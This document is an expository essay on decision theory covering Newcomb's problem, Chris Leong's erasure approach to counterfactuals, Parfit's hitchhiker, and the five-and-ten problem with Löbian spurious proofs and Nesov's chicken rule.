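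The answer depends on how the modeller draws the diagram because, as Soares and Fallenstein pointed out, the agent's action becomes a single node only when someone coarse-grains the model. In the example with the Monday scan, a modeller could merge the agent's states on both days into one node for "what she is like". Setting that node changes both the scan and the act, so taking one box wins. If the modeller instead draws one node for her brain on Monday and another for her act on Tuesday, setting the second node leaves the scan unchanged, so taking both boxes wins. Both diagrams are coarse-grained models of the same neurons. To set the algorithm's output, the modeller must also separate the algorithm from the physical processes that run it.

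### Full or empty, right or wrong

The result can also depend on how the agent describes the states of the world, even if the act stays the same. A simple way to calculate expected utility is to give each state S a probability that doesn't depend on the act:

EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ) × U(A and Sᵢ)

If the states are "full" and "empty", taking both boxes wins by $1,000, as before. But the agent could instead use the states "prediction right" and "prediction wrong":

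| | Prediction right (99%) | Prediction wrong (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes both | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Taking one box now has an expected value of $990,000, and taking both has one of $11,000. This table contains the same four payoffs as the first, and both tables are accurate.

Neither is more detailed than the other. There are four finer states, because the agent can be disposed to take one box or both, and the predictor can be right or wrong about her:

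| Her disposition | Predictor | Box |
|---|---|---|
| One box | Right | Full |
| One box | Wrong | Empty |
| Both | Right | Empty |
| Both | Wrong | Full |

"Full" merges the first and last rows, while "right" merges the first and third. Assigning fixed probabilities to "full" and "empty" holds the contents of the box constant when the act changes. Assigning fixed probabilities to "right" and "wrong" instead holds constant whether the prediction matches the act. Nisan's guesser faced the same choice between holding the coin fixed and holding fixed whether the guess matched it.

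Some ways of dividing up the states are even less useful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Lewis pointed out in 1981 that if all the outcomes within each state have the same utility, the formula gives every act the same total. This happens if an agent uses states such as "I end up with $1,000" and "I end up with $1,000,000". Her act then seems to make no difference, because the states already include its results.

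EDT avoids this problem because it uses P(Sᵢ | A) instead of P(Sᵢ). Given that the agent takes one box, "full" and "right" each have probability 0.99, so both tables give $990,000. Both give $11,000 for taking both boxes. More generally, EDT averages utility over all the cases in which the agent does A. Sorting those cases into groups doesn't change the average, as long as each group's value is the correct average for its cases. A contributor to the forum thread *Decision theory and partition dependence* explains that EDT needs only the probabilities, the act and the utility, while CDT also needs information about what the act can't affect.

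EDT's advice can still depend on how much the agent knows about herself. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that the agent's beliefs and desires cause both her choice and the prediction. If she already knows what they are, her act gives her no further evidence about whether the box is full, so EDT recommends taking both boxes. Adding detail about the agent can therefore reverse EDT's advice, even though regrouping the states can't. Critics object that some agents don't know their own beliefs and desires well enough for this, or don't know how these lead to a choice.

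CDT has to restrict the states. Lewis required each state to be a *dependency hypothesis*, a maximally specific claim about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on her act. If she cares only about money, Newcomb's problem has two:

- One box would give her $1,000,000, and both would give her $1,001,000.
- One box would give her nothing, and both would give her $1,000.

These match "full" and "empty". "Prediction right" isn't allowed because the act affects it. If the box is full, taking one box makes the prediction right and taking both makes it wrong.

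Gallow, in *Counterfactual decision theory is causal decision theory*, explains that Lewis called a set of states "rich" if, once we know the act and the state, adding a dependency hypothesis doesn't change the value. "Right" and "wrong" pass this test, since taking one box when the prediction is right is worth $1,000,000 whichever dependency hypothesis we add. But passing it isn't enough, because the problem is giving "right" the same probability for both acts.

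Another version of CDT keeps the "right" and "wrong" table and changes the probabilities. The agent asks how likely it is that the prediction *would be* right if she took one box. Since her act doesn't affect the prediction, this is p, the probability that the predictor expected her to take one box. The probability that it would be right if she took both is 1 − p. The totals are then:

EU(one box) = 1,000,000p
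EU(both) = 1,000(1 − p) + 1,001,000p

Taking both boxes is again better by $1,000. The forum contributor thinks this makes only a cosmetic difference, because the agent must know what her act can affect before she can find these probabilities. This seems right, but it isn't a problem for causal decision theory, which was always supposed to use causal information.

A follower of FDT can also use the simple formula, but her states must instead be independent of the output of F. The contents of the box depend on that output, so she can't use "full" and "empty". Whether the predictor makes an error doesn't depend on it, and Yudkowsky and Soares model the error as a separate random variable. So "right" and "wrong" are suitable states for FDT but not for CDT, and an agent has to know which kind of dependence matters before she can choose a table.

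### Small worlds

Lewis's dependency hypotheses are also too detailed for anyone to list. A real person with two boxes in front of her might care about taxes, her reputation and what sudden wealth would do to her family, and a maximally specific hypothesis would cover all of these. The two-state table is what the statistician Leonard Savage called a *small world*. *Making decisions in large worlds* explains that in a small world you can always look before you leap, while in a large world you have to cross some bridges when you come to them. Binmore's *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017) reports that Savage called it "preposterous" to apply his own theory outside a small world.

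The philosopher James Joyce objected that Lewis's version of CDT doesn't apply to the small-world decisions that people actually face. Stern's *Interventionist decision theory* (2017) tries to repair Lewis's theory with the help of causal models. Joyce's own solution, as the Stanford Encyclopedia describes it, lets the agent use coarse states but calculates the value of each entry in the table from complete possible worlds:

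U(A and S) = Σⱼ P^A(Wⱼ | S) × U(Wⱼ)

Each Wⱼ is a complete world, and P^A is the probability distribution that results from supposing that the agent does A. Supposing this means moving the probability of every world in which she doesn't do A to nearby worlds in which she does. Causal relations determine which worlds are nearby.

Suppose that taking both boxes when the opaque one is full makes her bag so heavy that it has a 1% chance of tearing, in which case she loses $200,000. The bag is in neither table. On Joyce's formula, the entry for taking both when the box is full falls by $2,000, from $1,001,000 to $999,000, which is less than she would get from one box. Someone still has to know about the bag, but the agent doesn't need a separate state for it.

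The recommendations of other theories of choice can also change with the level of detail. Risk-weighted expected utility theory allows an agent to give extra weight to bad outcomes, and small-world puzzles about people's dislike of risk help to motivate it. In *Risk writ large*, Thoma and Weisberg (2017) found that if such a puzzle is described in full detail in one natural way, the model meant to capture this dislike favours risk instead.

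Even with complete worlds, the agent needs to know which ones are nearby. In one world, she takes both boxes and the opaque one is empty. For Joyce, the opaque box is still empty in a nearby world where she takes only that box, because her act doesn't cause the prediction. If we instead count worlds as near when they preserve the link between her decision function and the prediction, the box is probably full in a nearby world where she takes only that box.

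## Newcomb's problem with a transparent box: erasing information

In Newcomb's problem, the agent can't see into the opaque box, so the description fits an agent who takes one box as well as one who takes both. In the transparent version, she can see into that box. A perfect predictor has already put $1,000,000 in it if she would take only that box on seeing it full, and has otherwise left it empty. The other box still contains $1,000. The agent sees the $1,000,000. Should she take one box or both?

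Only one of these acts is consistent with the description. The box is full, so the predictor predicted that she would take only that box if she saw it full. The predictor is never wrong, and she does see it full, so she will take only that box.

She might respond differently to a full box and an empty one, which gives four possible policies:

| If she sees it full | If she sees it empty | What she finds | What she gets |
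|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one | Takes one | Full | $1,000,000 |
| Takes one | Takes both | Full | $1,000,000 |
| Takes both | Takes one | Empty | $0 |
| Takes both | Takes both | Empty | $1,000 |

No agent in the table sees $1,000,000 and takes both boxes. The third policy shows why the predictor has to forecast the agent's response to a *full* box. An alternative rule would be to fill the box exactly when the agent ends up taking only one box. Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, an article in an online reference work, points out that no predictor could follow that rule with an agent who takes both boxes when she sees a full box and only one when she sees an empty box.

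The contents of the box also give the agent information about her own future. Arbital describes a trick that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Jack LaSota noticed. Suppose she has until the evening to choose and resolves to take one box only if the S&P 500 share index rises that day. If she finds the box full and the predictor is perfect, the index will rise, so she can buy shares.

In *Reference Post* (2020), Chris Leong calls a decision problem *trivial* if the agent has only one option. The natural answer to "What should the agent do?" is "the only thing it can do", which is correct but unhelpful. We can also read the question as asking us to compare that act with others, but then we have to add alternatives that the problem's description doesn't contain. Leong thinks both readings are legitimate as long as we don't mix them. A student with an exam in a week mixes them by reasoning that the result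 has been fixed since the start of time, and then choosing the beach over studying. If only one future is possible, the student has no second option to choose. Comparing the beach with studying requires adding a second option, and its result may differ from the first.

### The erasure method

Leong's way of adding alternatives is *erasure*, which means dropping or relaxing information about the agent or the situation until more than one action is consistent with what remains. For the transparent box, the method in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* works like this:

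1. Drop the information about which act the agent will take.
2. Drop the fact that she sees a full box, because anyone who knows that fact and the rules can work out her act again.
3. Keep the rules, the amounts of money and the predictor's perfect accuracy.
4. List the agents that are consistent with what remains, and let the predictor respond to each one.
5. Compare what they receive.

An agent who takes one box sees $1,000,000 and receives it. An agent who takes both boxes sees an empty box and receives $1,000. The one-boxer does better, so Leong endorses one-boxing. Both alternatives are raw counterfactuals, since in each the agent's past and the prediction are consistent with her act.

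Leong writes in the summary that the reward depends only on whether the agent ultimately takes one box or both. The third policy in the table is an exception, because that agent finds the box empty, takes only that box and gets nothing. The comparison works if "one-boxer" means someone who *would* take only that box after seeing that it was full.

The controversial second step changes whose winnings count, from those of an agent looking at $1,000,000 to those of an agent at the end of the game, whatever she saw. Causal and evidential decision theorists wouldn't accept this change. Arbital considers a predictor that is right about 99% of the time, so an agent who sees a full box can consider taking both without contradiction. CDT then recommends both boxes because her act can't affect what is in them. EDT, which recommended one box when she couldn't see inside, now also recommends both, because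 she already knows the box is full and taking it alone can't give her further good news. If she imagines taking both, she concludes that the predictor has made a mistake. FDT still recommends one box.

A commenter on Leong's post observed that academic decision theorists tend to judge advice on the assumption that the agent is already in the situation. By that standard, leaving the $1,000 behind is a mistake. The commenter preferred to credit a theory for the situations it makes possible, and a policy of taking both boxes makes it impossible to find the $1,000,000. Erasing the observation that the box is full assumes this second standard, so it gives a two-boxer no independent reason to change her mind.

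### Why Leong does not simply add noise

Leong wants to forget particular pieces of information and leave alone those that affect the outcome. He says the key difference between his method and shminux's is that he isn't "just adding noise to the model".

Suppose we blur the description of the transparent-box problem by letting the predictor make random errors 1% of the time. An agent can now see a full box and take both, so two-boxing becomes a second consistent act. It also looks better than one-boxing, because she leaves with $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000.

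Noise doesn't always reverse the advice. With the same 1% error rate, consider an agent who takes one box if it is full and both if it is empty, and another who always takes both. Before either sees anything, their expected winnings are:

EU(one if full) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010
EU(always both) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000

So keeping the sight of the full box, more than the noise itself, makes two-boxing look better. Leong objects to noise for a separate reason in an earlier post, *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*. An agent may reasonably want to act differently against a perfect predictor than against one with even a tiny error rate, and a method that replaces the first with the second can't represent this difference.

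Leong's description of what to forget doesn't quite fit his own example. He proposes forgetting information that doesn't affect the outcome. The details of how the agent reasons fit that description, since the money depends on what she would do and not on why. But he also erases whether the box is full, even though that affects her winnings by $1,000,000. He needs to erase it because it reveals her choice.

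### When one choice leads to another

It is also possible to erase too much. In a harder example, Leong adds a second stage to the game. An agent who takes one box gets a further choice between $1,000 and $2,000, and an agent who takes both gets a further choice between $0 and $10 million. With the money from the boxes, the totals are:

| First choice | Second choice | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
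| One box | $2,000 | $1,002,000 |
| Both boxes | $0 | $1,000 |
| Both boxes | $10,000,000 | $10,001,000 |

If we erase everything about how the agent decides, some of the remaining one-boxers take $1,000 at the second stage and others take $2,000, so "takes one box" has no single reward, just as a Medium cholesterol total had no single risk. The problem is much worse for "takes both boxes", where the two totals differ by $10 million.

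If we keep the information that the agent maximises her winnings, we can infer that she will take the larger sum at the second stage. But this information also determines her first choice, so again only one act is possible. We seem to need the information to predict her later choices, but to have to erase it to leave her first choice open.

Leong solves this by combining the choices into one policy. A policy specifies whether to take one box or both, what to do at the second stage after taking one, and what to do there after taking both. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 such policies, and each has exactly one total. Under the best ones, the agent takes both boxes and then the $10 million. We can now safely forget that she maximises her winnings, because the policies under which she throws money away at the second stage have lower totals.

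Averaging over the second stage would be simpler, but it can favor the wrong first choice. If we replace the $10 million with $1.5 million and give each later choice equal weight, one-boxing averages $1,001,500 and two-boxing averages $751,000. But an agent who takes both boxes and then the $1.5 million gets $1,501,000, more than any one-boxer. The two-boxing average is lower only because it includes agents who turn down the $1.5 million and get nothing in its place.

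Leong first proposes that erasure applies to problems in which the reward depends only on what the agent does or what a predictor expects it to do. A game might instead reward agents who choose by alphabetical order and punish everyone who reasons in another way. Such a game seems unfair, and forgetting how the agent reasons would erase something that affects the reward.

However, some games that depend on more than the output seem fair to Leong. Suppose a program must answer A or B, and its reward depends on both its answer and whether it runs for a short or a long time. A program that can work out the four rewards, and then either answer at once or keep running first, can get the best reward in every version of the game. But a program that also has to handle many other problems, or check its calculations, may take too long to count as short. Leong concludes that fairness can be a matter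 of degree, depending on how much extra work a program can do and still finish within the short time.

### Inputs that represent impossible situations

Step 4 of the erasure method still has a gap. The predictor has to work out what a two-boxer would do on seeing a full box, but a two-boxer can never see one, so the question starts from a contradiction.

*Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* discusses the same difficulty in Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds a hitchhiker stranded in the desert and will take him to town only if he will pay her $50 on arrival. Staying in the desert is as bad for him as losing $1,000,000. The driver is a perfect predictor, so a hitchhiker who never pays will never reach town. The difficulty is to explain what the driver is predicting when she predicts that he wouldn't pay in town.

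Leong's answer is to divide the agent's reasoning into two parts. The first part, f, takes a series of observations and returns a number that stands for a situation:

- 1 means being in the desert at the start;
- 2 means being in town;
- 3 means still being in the desert after the driver has gone.

The second part, d, takes the number and returns an act. Let o be the observations that a paying hitchhiker would make on arriving in town, so f(o) = 2. The driver predicts the hitchhiker's act by computing d(f(o)). If he never pays, d(2) is "don't pay", so the driver leaves him behind. If he always pays, d(2) is "pay", so he reaches town and loses only $50.

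There is no contradiction because the driver only needs to know how the non-payer's decision procedure responds to the number 2. She doesn't need to put him in town, since a procedure can have a response to an input it never receives. Similarly, a two-boxer has a response to the input "the box is full", and the predictor can use it to decide whether to fill the box. The prediction for a two-boxer is then well defined, and so is her reward of $1,000.

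Leong later noticed that *updateless decision theory* (UDT) already does something very similar. A UDT agent picks the policy that looks best before taking any observations into account, then follows it whatever it observes. Leong thinks his version helps clarify that such a policy includes responses to observations the agent could never make. UDT specifies how to choose once we know which predictions and choices depend on each other, whereas Leong wants to explain how to find those dependencies.

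Leong also suggested extending the device to questions like "What if the thousandth digit of pi were even?" An agent can respond to an input that reports an even digit without making the digit even. But as he acknowledges, this gives little guidance on solving such problems. We can know how an agent would respond to a false report without knowing what else to suppose would be different if the digit were even.

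The commenter on Leong's erasure post also doubted that there is always a separate input for a predictor to replace with a false one, because an agent may learn what it is going to do from its own reasoning, without any outside message.

The same commenter disagreed with Leong about what an agent achieves by having a response to an impossible situation. Suppose a host serves only dishes that it predicts its guest will eat. Both accounts recommend that a guest who dislikes pudding be disposed to refuse it, even though she knows that she will eat whatever the host serves. The commenter thinks that this disposition makes the pudding dinner impossible, in line with Soares's view that decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent. Leong replied that any situation someone is in must already be consistent, so the guest can't literally make her own situation inconsistent. She can only have a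 response that prevents the host from serving her pudding.

### Seen, or simulated as seen

In November 2019 Leong revised his account in *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing*. He had come to think that asking an agent to forget a full box was a poor way to describe what was going on. The post identifies three assumptions that can't all be true of a two-boxer:

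- she sees $1,000,000 in the box;
- the money is there only if the predictor expects her to take one box on seeing it;
- the predictor is perfect.

His new proposal relaxes the first assumption from "the agent sees a full box" to "the agent sees a full box, *or* the predictor simulates her seeing one". A one-boxer meets this condition by actually seeing the money. For a two-boxer, the predictor simulates her seeing the money, finds that she would take both boxes, and leaves the box empty, so she meets the condition only through the simulation.

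The best policy is the same as before, and the two descriptions are nearly equivalent, because the original problem already included a predictor that considers how the agent would respond to a full box. But Leong thinks the new wording makes it easier to argue that we are still discussing the same problem. He decided that "What should I erase?" had been a misleading question, and that the question to ask was "What assumption should I erase or relax?"

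One commenter didn't see why any of this was necessary. If the agent is a two-boxer, the predictor can simulate her, show the simulation a full box and see what happens. The commenter wrote a short program in the language Haskell to show that two-boxing is a consistent outcome, and asked Leong which part he disagreed with. The idea is easy to express if a is the function from what the agent sees to what she does:

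contents = full if a(full) = "one", otherwise empty
act = a(contents)

For an agent who always takes both boxes, a(full) is "both", so the box is empty. The value of a(empty) is also "both", and the calculation contains no contradiction.

Leong did not object to the program itself, but replied that a valid proof can't show that its premises represent the original question. In the usual statement of the problem, *you* see a full box. The program replaces this with the claim that you or a simulation of you sees one. Leong accepted the replacement but wanted a reason for it. The commenter then agreed that there was no real dispute, since Leong was trying to justify what people were already doing. This seems right. The program shows how to calculate the answer once we relax the assumption, but anyone who takes the original wording literally will say that the program describes a different problem.

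Another objection is that the agent doesn't need to forget or relax anything. If the predictor works by running a detailed simulation, an agent who sees a full box may herself be the simulated agent. She can then know that she sees $1,000,000 and still be uncertain whether her act will determine what the real box contains.

This gives even a causal decision theorist a reason to take one box, provided that she cares about the real agent's winnings. Let s be the probability that she is in the simulation. If she is real, taking both boxes gains $1,000. If she is simulated, taking both leaves the real agent with an empty box and $1,000, whereas taking one would have given the real agent at least $1,000,000. Taking one box is therefore better whenever:

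s × 999,000 > (1 − s) × 1,000

This is true if s is above 0.1%. An agent who thinks she is equally likely to be real or simulated should take one box without any erasure.

But the argument depends on how the predictor works. Leong points out that the predictor might use general facts about how an agent reasons to predict her choice, without fully simulating her. Even a simulation needs to match only her decisions, and might otherwise be nothing like her. If nobody inside the predictor could be wondering which box to take, the agent knows she is the real one and s is zero.

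Another commenter replied that no sharp line separates an agent from a simulation of her. We could replace her neurons with electronic parts one at a time, then gradually turn those into software, and there would be no obvious point at which she stopped being herself. The commenter concluded that decision theory should apply the same rule to the agent and her copies. Leong accepts that some simulations might count as the agent, but objects to assuming that all of them do. He compares an accurate simulation to a forged autograph. Even if the forgery matches the singer's signature atom for atom, a seller who describes it as genuine is lying.

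### Deciding what counts as the same problem

Leong's list of three assumptions raises a further difficulty, which is that relaxing any one of them makes two-boxing consistent. The answer depends on which one we choose:

| Assumption relaxed | One box | Both boxes | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent actually sees the money | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | One box |
| The predictor is perfect | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | Both boxes |
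| The money depends on the prediction | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | Both boxes |

In the last two rows, the agent still sees a full box, so we compare two acts with the money already there. Only the first row supports one-boxing. We can't choose between the rows by consistency alone, since all three give consistent alternatives.

Leong says relaxing the first assumption is natural as a matter of "social convention and not mathematics". People who discuss the problem usually treat the predictor's accuracy and the rule for filling the box as fixed features of the game, and the contents of the box as something that could have been different. The problem's wording encourages this, because "the predictor fills the box only for one-boxers" sounds like a rule for every way the game could go, while "you see $1,000,000" sounds like a report of how it went this time.

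Convention can help determine whether someone made a good decision because it affects which games we compare when the description allows only one outcome. It doesn't affect how much money anyone receives in a fully specified game. But this makes it hard to use convention against a causal theorist, who has a different convention for the same words. A causal theorist takes "you see $1,000,000" as fixed because the agent can't do anything about it, and then asks whether the agent should also take $1,000.

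Leong's *What makes counterfactuals comparable?* (2020) explores another way to choose between alternatives. Comparing healthy people who took aspirin with untreated cancer patients doesn't show how well aspirin relieves pain, because the groups already differ in a way that affects pain. Two-boxers similarly object to comparing an agent who has a full box with one who has an empty box. Leong asks how a one-boxer could answer this objection while still rejecting the comparison between smokers who have a lesion and abstainers who don't, but he leaves the question open.

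One commenter proposed that two scenarios are comparable if both are possible in the agent's model and consistent with what the agent has observed. When an alternative isn't consistent, people often relax the model in similar ways without saying so. Someone who knows that May has 31 days can easily imagine it with 30, but will find a May with 370 days absurd. Leong thought this was close to his erasure approach, but said he had by then moved away from that approach. He had realised that people don't form counterfactuals only by erasing information.

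### The circularity worry

Leong asks in *The Nature of Counterfactuals* why people don't construct crazy counterfactuals, if they construct them at all and have some freedom in how they do it. He could imagine, for example, that publishing a post would make the world explode. The obvious reply is that agents who reason this way would make bad decisions.

But to say that they *would* make bad decisions, we have to imagine how they would do in various possible worlds, and we have to choose which worlds to include. If we include only the actual world and one with unicorns and fountains of gold, we will probably make bad decisions. To explain why this set of worlds is a poor one, we have to imagine how an agent who used it would do in some set of worlds, which we again have to choose.

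Leong describes the problem using a set W of worlds that an agent considers possible. Because the agent uses W to judge ways of making decisions, its judgments confirm the assumptions it began with. It will approve of other agents who rely on W, and will usually disapprove of those who use a different set and reach different decisions.

In Newcomb's problem with a transparent box, someone who compares policies across worlds with full and empty boxes will find that one-boxers do better, while someone who considers only worlds in which the box is already full will find that two-boxers do better. Each can then use the result to defend their choice of worlds.

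Leong thinks this kind of circle is tolerable. Every chain of reasons must end somewhere, and he would rather it ended in beliefs that support one another than in a belief with no support. He compares his view with Immanuel Kant's claim that the mind imposes certain basic concepts on experience. Kant thought we know some things about space and time before any experiment, but Einstein's theory of relativity later changed physicists' understanding of both. Leong wants his starting assumptions to be revisable in light of evidence in the same way. However, he says he struggled to turn the idea into a concrete theory of counterfactuals, or even to explain how it helps to produce one.

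The LessWrong user tailcalled proposed a way out of the circularity in *Some thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"*, which won a prize Leong had offered for responses. On this view, people made up counterfactuals but not causality. Evolution produces many organisms with slightly different DNA, and the real effects of those differences determine which organisms survive. Selection in a causal world should then favour organisms that reason causally, without anything having to imagine a possible world first.

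This is a promising explanation of why people's counterfactuals are mostly sensible. It is less useful for unusual problems, because organisms did not evolve among perfect predictors. If we tested many agents against a perfect predictor, those who would take only one box after seeing that it was full would leave with more money. Causal theorists already accept this, so we would again have to decide what the test was supposed to measure.

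### Is there always something to erase?

Leong's boldest claim about erasure is that if you can't find information to erase that gives perfectly consistent alternatives, "you don't have a decision theory problem". The claim is plausible if every detail of the transparent box is held fixed. If the box is full, the predictor is perfect and the agent is the person looking at the money, the agent doesn't have two consistent acts to compare.

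There is nearly always *something* to erase, even when there is no decision to make. If we forget enough about a falling stone and the laws of physics, for example, it is consistent for the stone to go up or down. Leong must therefore mean that there has to be *suitable* information to erase, but he has no general rule for what is suitable. The commenter who raised the pudding case said that forgetting "has so many free parameters" that it hardly simplifies the original problem. Leong answered that broad approaches to ethics, such as virtue ethics, leave just as much open, that he had at least given examples, and that he hadn't spent much time on how to determine what to forget.

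Besides erasure, *Reference Post* lists causal surgery and FDT's supposition that a program gives a different output as ways to get alternatives. With surgery, we can leave the box full and set the agent's act to "both", then compare $1,001,000 with $1,000,000. A defender of Leong could reply that surgery also drops information, because it removes the link between the agent's past and her act. But if every way of producing alternatives counts as erasure, the claim is true almost by definition and doesn't determine which alternatives to use. Another commenter on *What makes counterfactuals comparable?* suggested that a person can always consider a counterfactual in a separate mental compartment, without giving up any knowledge that conflicts with it.

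The blog post *Against Newcomb* (2025) goes further than Leong and argues that even the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem can't be a decision problem. According to the post, either something fixes the agent's act whatever she thinks about the payoffs, in which case she has no choice to make, or her deliberation determines her act, in which case she can't know in advance that the prediction will match it. The second half seems wrong. We can know that two working calculators will give the same answer to a sum before we know the answer. Similarly, an agent who is still deliberating can know that an accurate simulation of her deliberation will match her choice. She loses her uncertainty about what she will choose only when she sees the prediction, as she does when the box is transparent.

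Whether there is a decision problem also depends on who is deciding. Leong's outside observer judges an agent in a completely described world. His critic starts from what they call a "world with a hole in it", where a designer has yet to choose which agent to put in the hole. The designer of an agent for the transparent-box game can compare all four policies without forgetting anything, because no agent has entered the room and the predictor has not filled the box. Once the designer has written the program, however, the agent faces a complete world. If it can read its own code, it may be able to work out what it will do, and it can't use the designer's uncertainty to treat other choices as still possible.

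## A program that knows its own code: the choice between $5 and $10

A program that can read its own code can choose badly even when nobody is predicting it. In the *five-and-ten problem*, a program whose only goal is money must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. It should take the $10, but *Embedded Agency* describes a reasonable-looking program that proves it would get nothing by taking the $10, and so takes the $5. Because the $10 is obviously better, the example isolates the question of how a program should work out the result of an action it won't take.

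### A proof that makes itself true

The world, U, pays the program, A, the value of whichever bill it takes:

```
U():
    if A() = 10, return 10
    if A() = 5, return 5

A():
    search for a proof, with x and y chosen from 0, 5 and 10, of
        "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y"
    if the search finds one with x > y, return 5
    otherwise, return 10
```

The program and its environment can each refer to the other's complete code. The program searches for proofs in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also describe what programs do. It gives up after a fixed but very long time. It takes the $5 only if it finds a proof that the $5 pays more. A designer would expect it never to find such a proof, but it always finds one if the search is long enough.

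The problem arises because formal logic treats "if P then Q" as false only when P is true and Q is false. So if the program takes the $5, "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" and "if A() = 10 then U() = 10" are both true, because A() is not 10. Logicians call such sentences vacuously true.

Let S be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". If the program proves S, it takes the $5, and if it takes the $5, S is true. This reasoning is circular and doesn't yet explain why the program proves S. It seems just as consistent for S to be false and unprovable while the program takes the $10.

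Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, rules that out. It states that if a system can prove □P → P, where □P means "P is provable", then it can prove P. A consistent system can therefore prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for sentences P that it can prove anyway. This is surprising, because we might expect a good system to be able to prove this for every sentence.

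The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "if L is provable, then P". Suppose L is provable. The system can then also prove that L is provable, and from these two it can prove P. We are assuming that P is true if it is provable, so P is true. We have shown that if L is provable, then P, which is L itself. So L is provable, and therefore P is too.

Applied to the two bills, the argument goes like this:

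1. Suppose that S is provable. A long enough search finds the proof.
2. S has x = 5 and y = 0, so the program returns 5.
3. U then returns 5, which makes the first half of S true. The second half is true because A() is not 10.
4. So if S is provable, S is true. The formal system can carry out this reasoning itself, because it has the code of both programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, S is provable.
6. The program finds the proof and takes the $5.

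Every sentence the program proves is true, but it mistakenly uses a vacuous truth about the $10 as information about what would happen if it took the $10. *Embedded Agency* calls this a *spurious proof* and points out that more computation can't correct the error, since the program never takes the $10 and so never observes the result.

The program takes the $5 because its code checks for a proof in favour of the $5 and takes the $10 only if it finds none. If we swapped the two bills in the code, the same argument would lead it to take the $10, for an equally bad reason.

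A program could instead search for any proof that compares the two acts, starting with the shortest. It would take the $10, because U is so simple that the genuine proof is very short. But if U has to run a long calculation before it pays out the $10, the genuine proof has to follow that calculation and gets longer, according to *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012). The spurious proof doesn't have to, so it stays about the same length. If the calculation leads U to pay $0 instead of $10, a program that relies on the spurious proof makes the right choice by luck.

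*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows more exactly how the order of the search matters. It analyses a program with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any given sentence has a proof. For each bill, the program tries the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one that it can prove would follow from taking that bill. If it tries $5 first for the $5 bill and $0 first for the $10 bill, then by Benson-Tilsen's theorem it takes the $5. If it instead tries $10 first for the $10 bill, with the same world and axioms, it takes the $10.

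### Keeping the program unsure of its choice

The spurious proof works by way of the fact that the program won't take the $10. One remedy is to make sure that nothing can prove this. Vladimir Nesov's *chicken rule* does so by having the program take any act that it proves it will not take. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), Vladimir Slepnev builds the rule into a program with three steps:

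1. If the formal system proves that A() is not a, for some act a, do a at once.
2. Otherwise, for each act, find a payoff that the system proves would follow.
3. Do the act with the highest payoff.

The system can prove "if A() = 10 then U() = 10" from the code of U alone. If it could also prove "if A() = 10 then U() = 0", it could prove that the program won't take the $10. The program would then take the $10 at step 1, and the system would have proved something false. So as long as the system proves only truths, it can't prove the second sentence, and the program takes the $10 because it is worth more.

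Slepnev calls this "playing chicken with the universe". The program is still deterministic, and a stronger formal system can prove which bill it takes, although the program's own system can't. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the broader claim that nobody can always predict a free agent, even with full information about the agent and no randomness in how it decides. Slepnev's program is only a limited example, since it defeats predictions made in one formal system.

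Benson-Tilsen shows that a program with a fixed search order will choose badly for some payoffs unless it tries the highest possible payoff first for every act. This order has the same effect as the chicken rule, because if the program ever proved that it wouldn't take the $10, it would record the highest payoff for the $10 and take it. But Benson-Tilsen is not happy with this remedy, because the program seems to sabotage its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether a program would keep the rule if it could edit its own code.

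*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* argues that the rule can also fail to prevent spurious conclusions about payoffs. Suppose a program always pictures the number 5 or 10 just before taking that bill. We might prove from a scan of the program that it will picture 5, without first proving which bill it takes. Taking the $10 would require it to picture 10 instead, so supposing that it takes the $10 leads to a contradiction, from which we can derive any payoff.

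This is a danger for a program with limited time, but not for one with a halting oracle. "It will picture 5" and "if it takes the $10, it will not picture 5" together imply that the program won't take the $10. The oracle detects that a proof of this exists, so the chicken rule applies. A program that can check only short proofs may find the spurious payoff but miss the proof that it won't take the $10.

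*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives an example that is harder to fix. A program chooses between a safe option that pays 5 and a risky option that pays 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. Mathematicians are nearly certain that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so the risky option is better. The program takes the risky option only if it can prove that doing so pays 10.

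Suppose the program takes the risky option. Then arithmetic must have proved that this option pays 10. Arithmetic can also prove that the program takes it, and so that the program gets 10. Since the program gets 10 only if arithmetic is consistent, arithmetic has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that, so the payoff is 0. Arithmetic can formalize this argument and therefore proves "if the program takes the risky option, it gets 0", so the program takes the safe option.

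The proof works back from the act to what must have caused it, a successful search for a proof. As the post points out, an intervention on a causal diagram would block this step, but logic has no agreed equivalent.

The chicken rule doesn't supply one either. Suppose arithmetic proves that the risky option pays 0. A program with the chicken rule would still take that option only if arithmetic also proved something that contradicts this. Arithmetic would then be inconsistent, and the option would pay 0. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic therefore proves that the risky option pays 0, and the program takes the 5. Abram Demski's Troll Bridge problem has the same structure.

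*Embedded Agency* argues against the suggestion that ordinary uncertainty will solve the problem. A program that knows its own code perfectly may still be unsure of its hardware, but if it is 95% sure that it faces the two bills, it can go wrong in the same way within that 95%. *Epsilon-exploration* is a stronger measure, because the program actually takes each act occasionally, at random, and learns from the results. If it takes the wrong bill 1% of the time, it loses an average of 5 cents a round and soon learns what both bills are worth.

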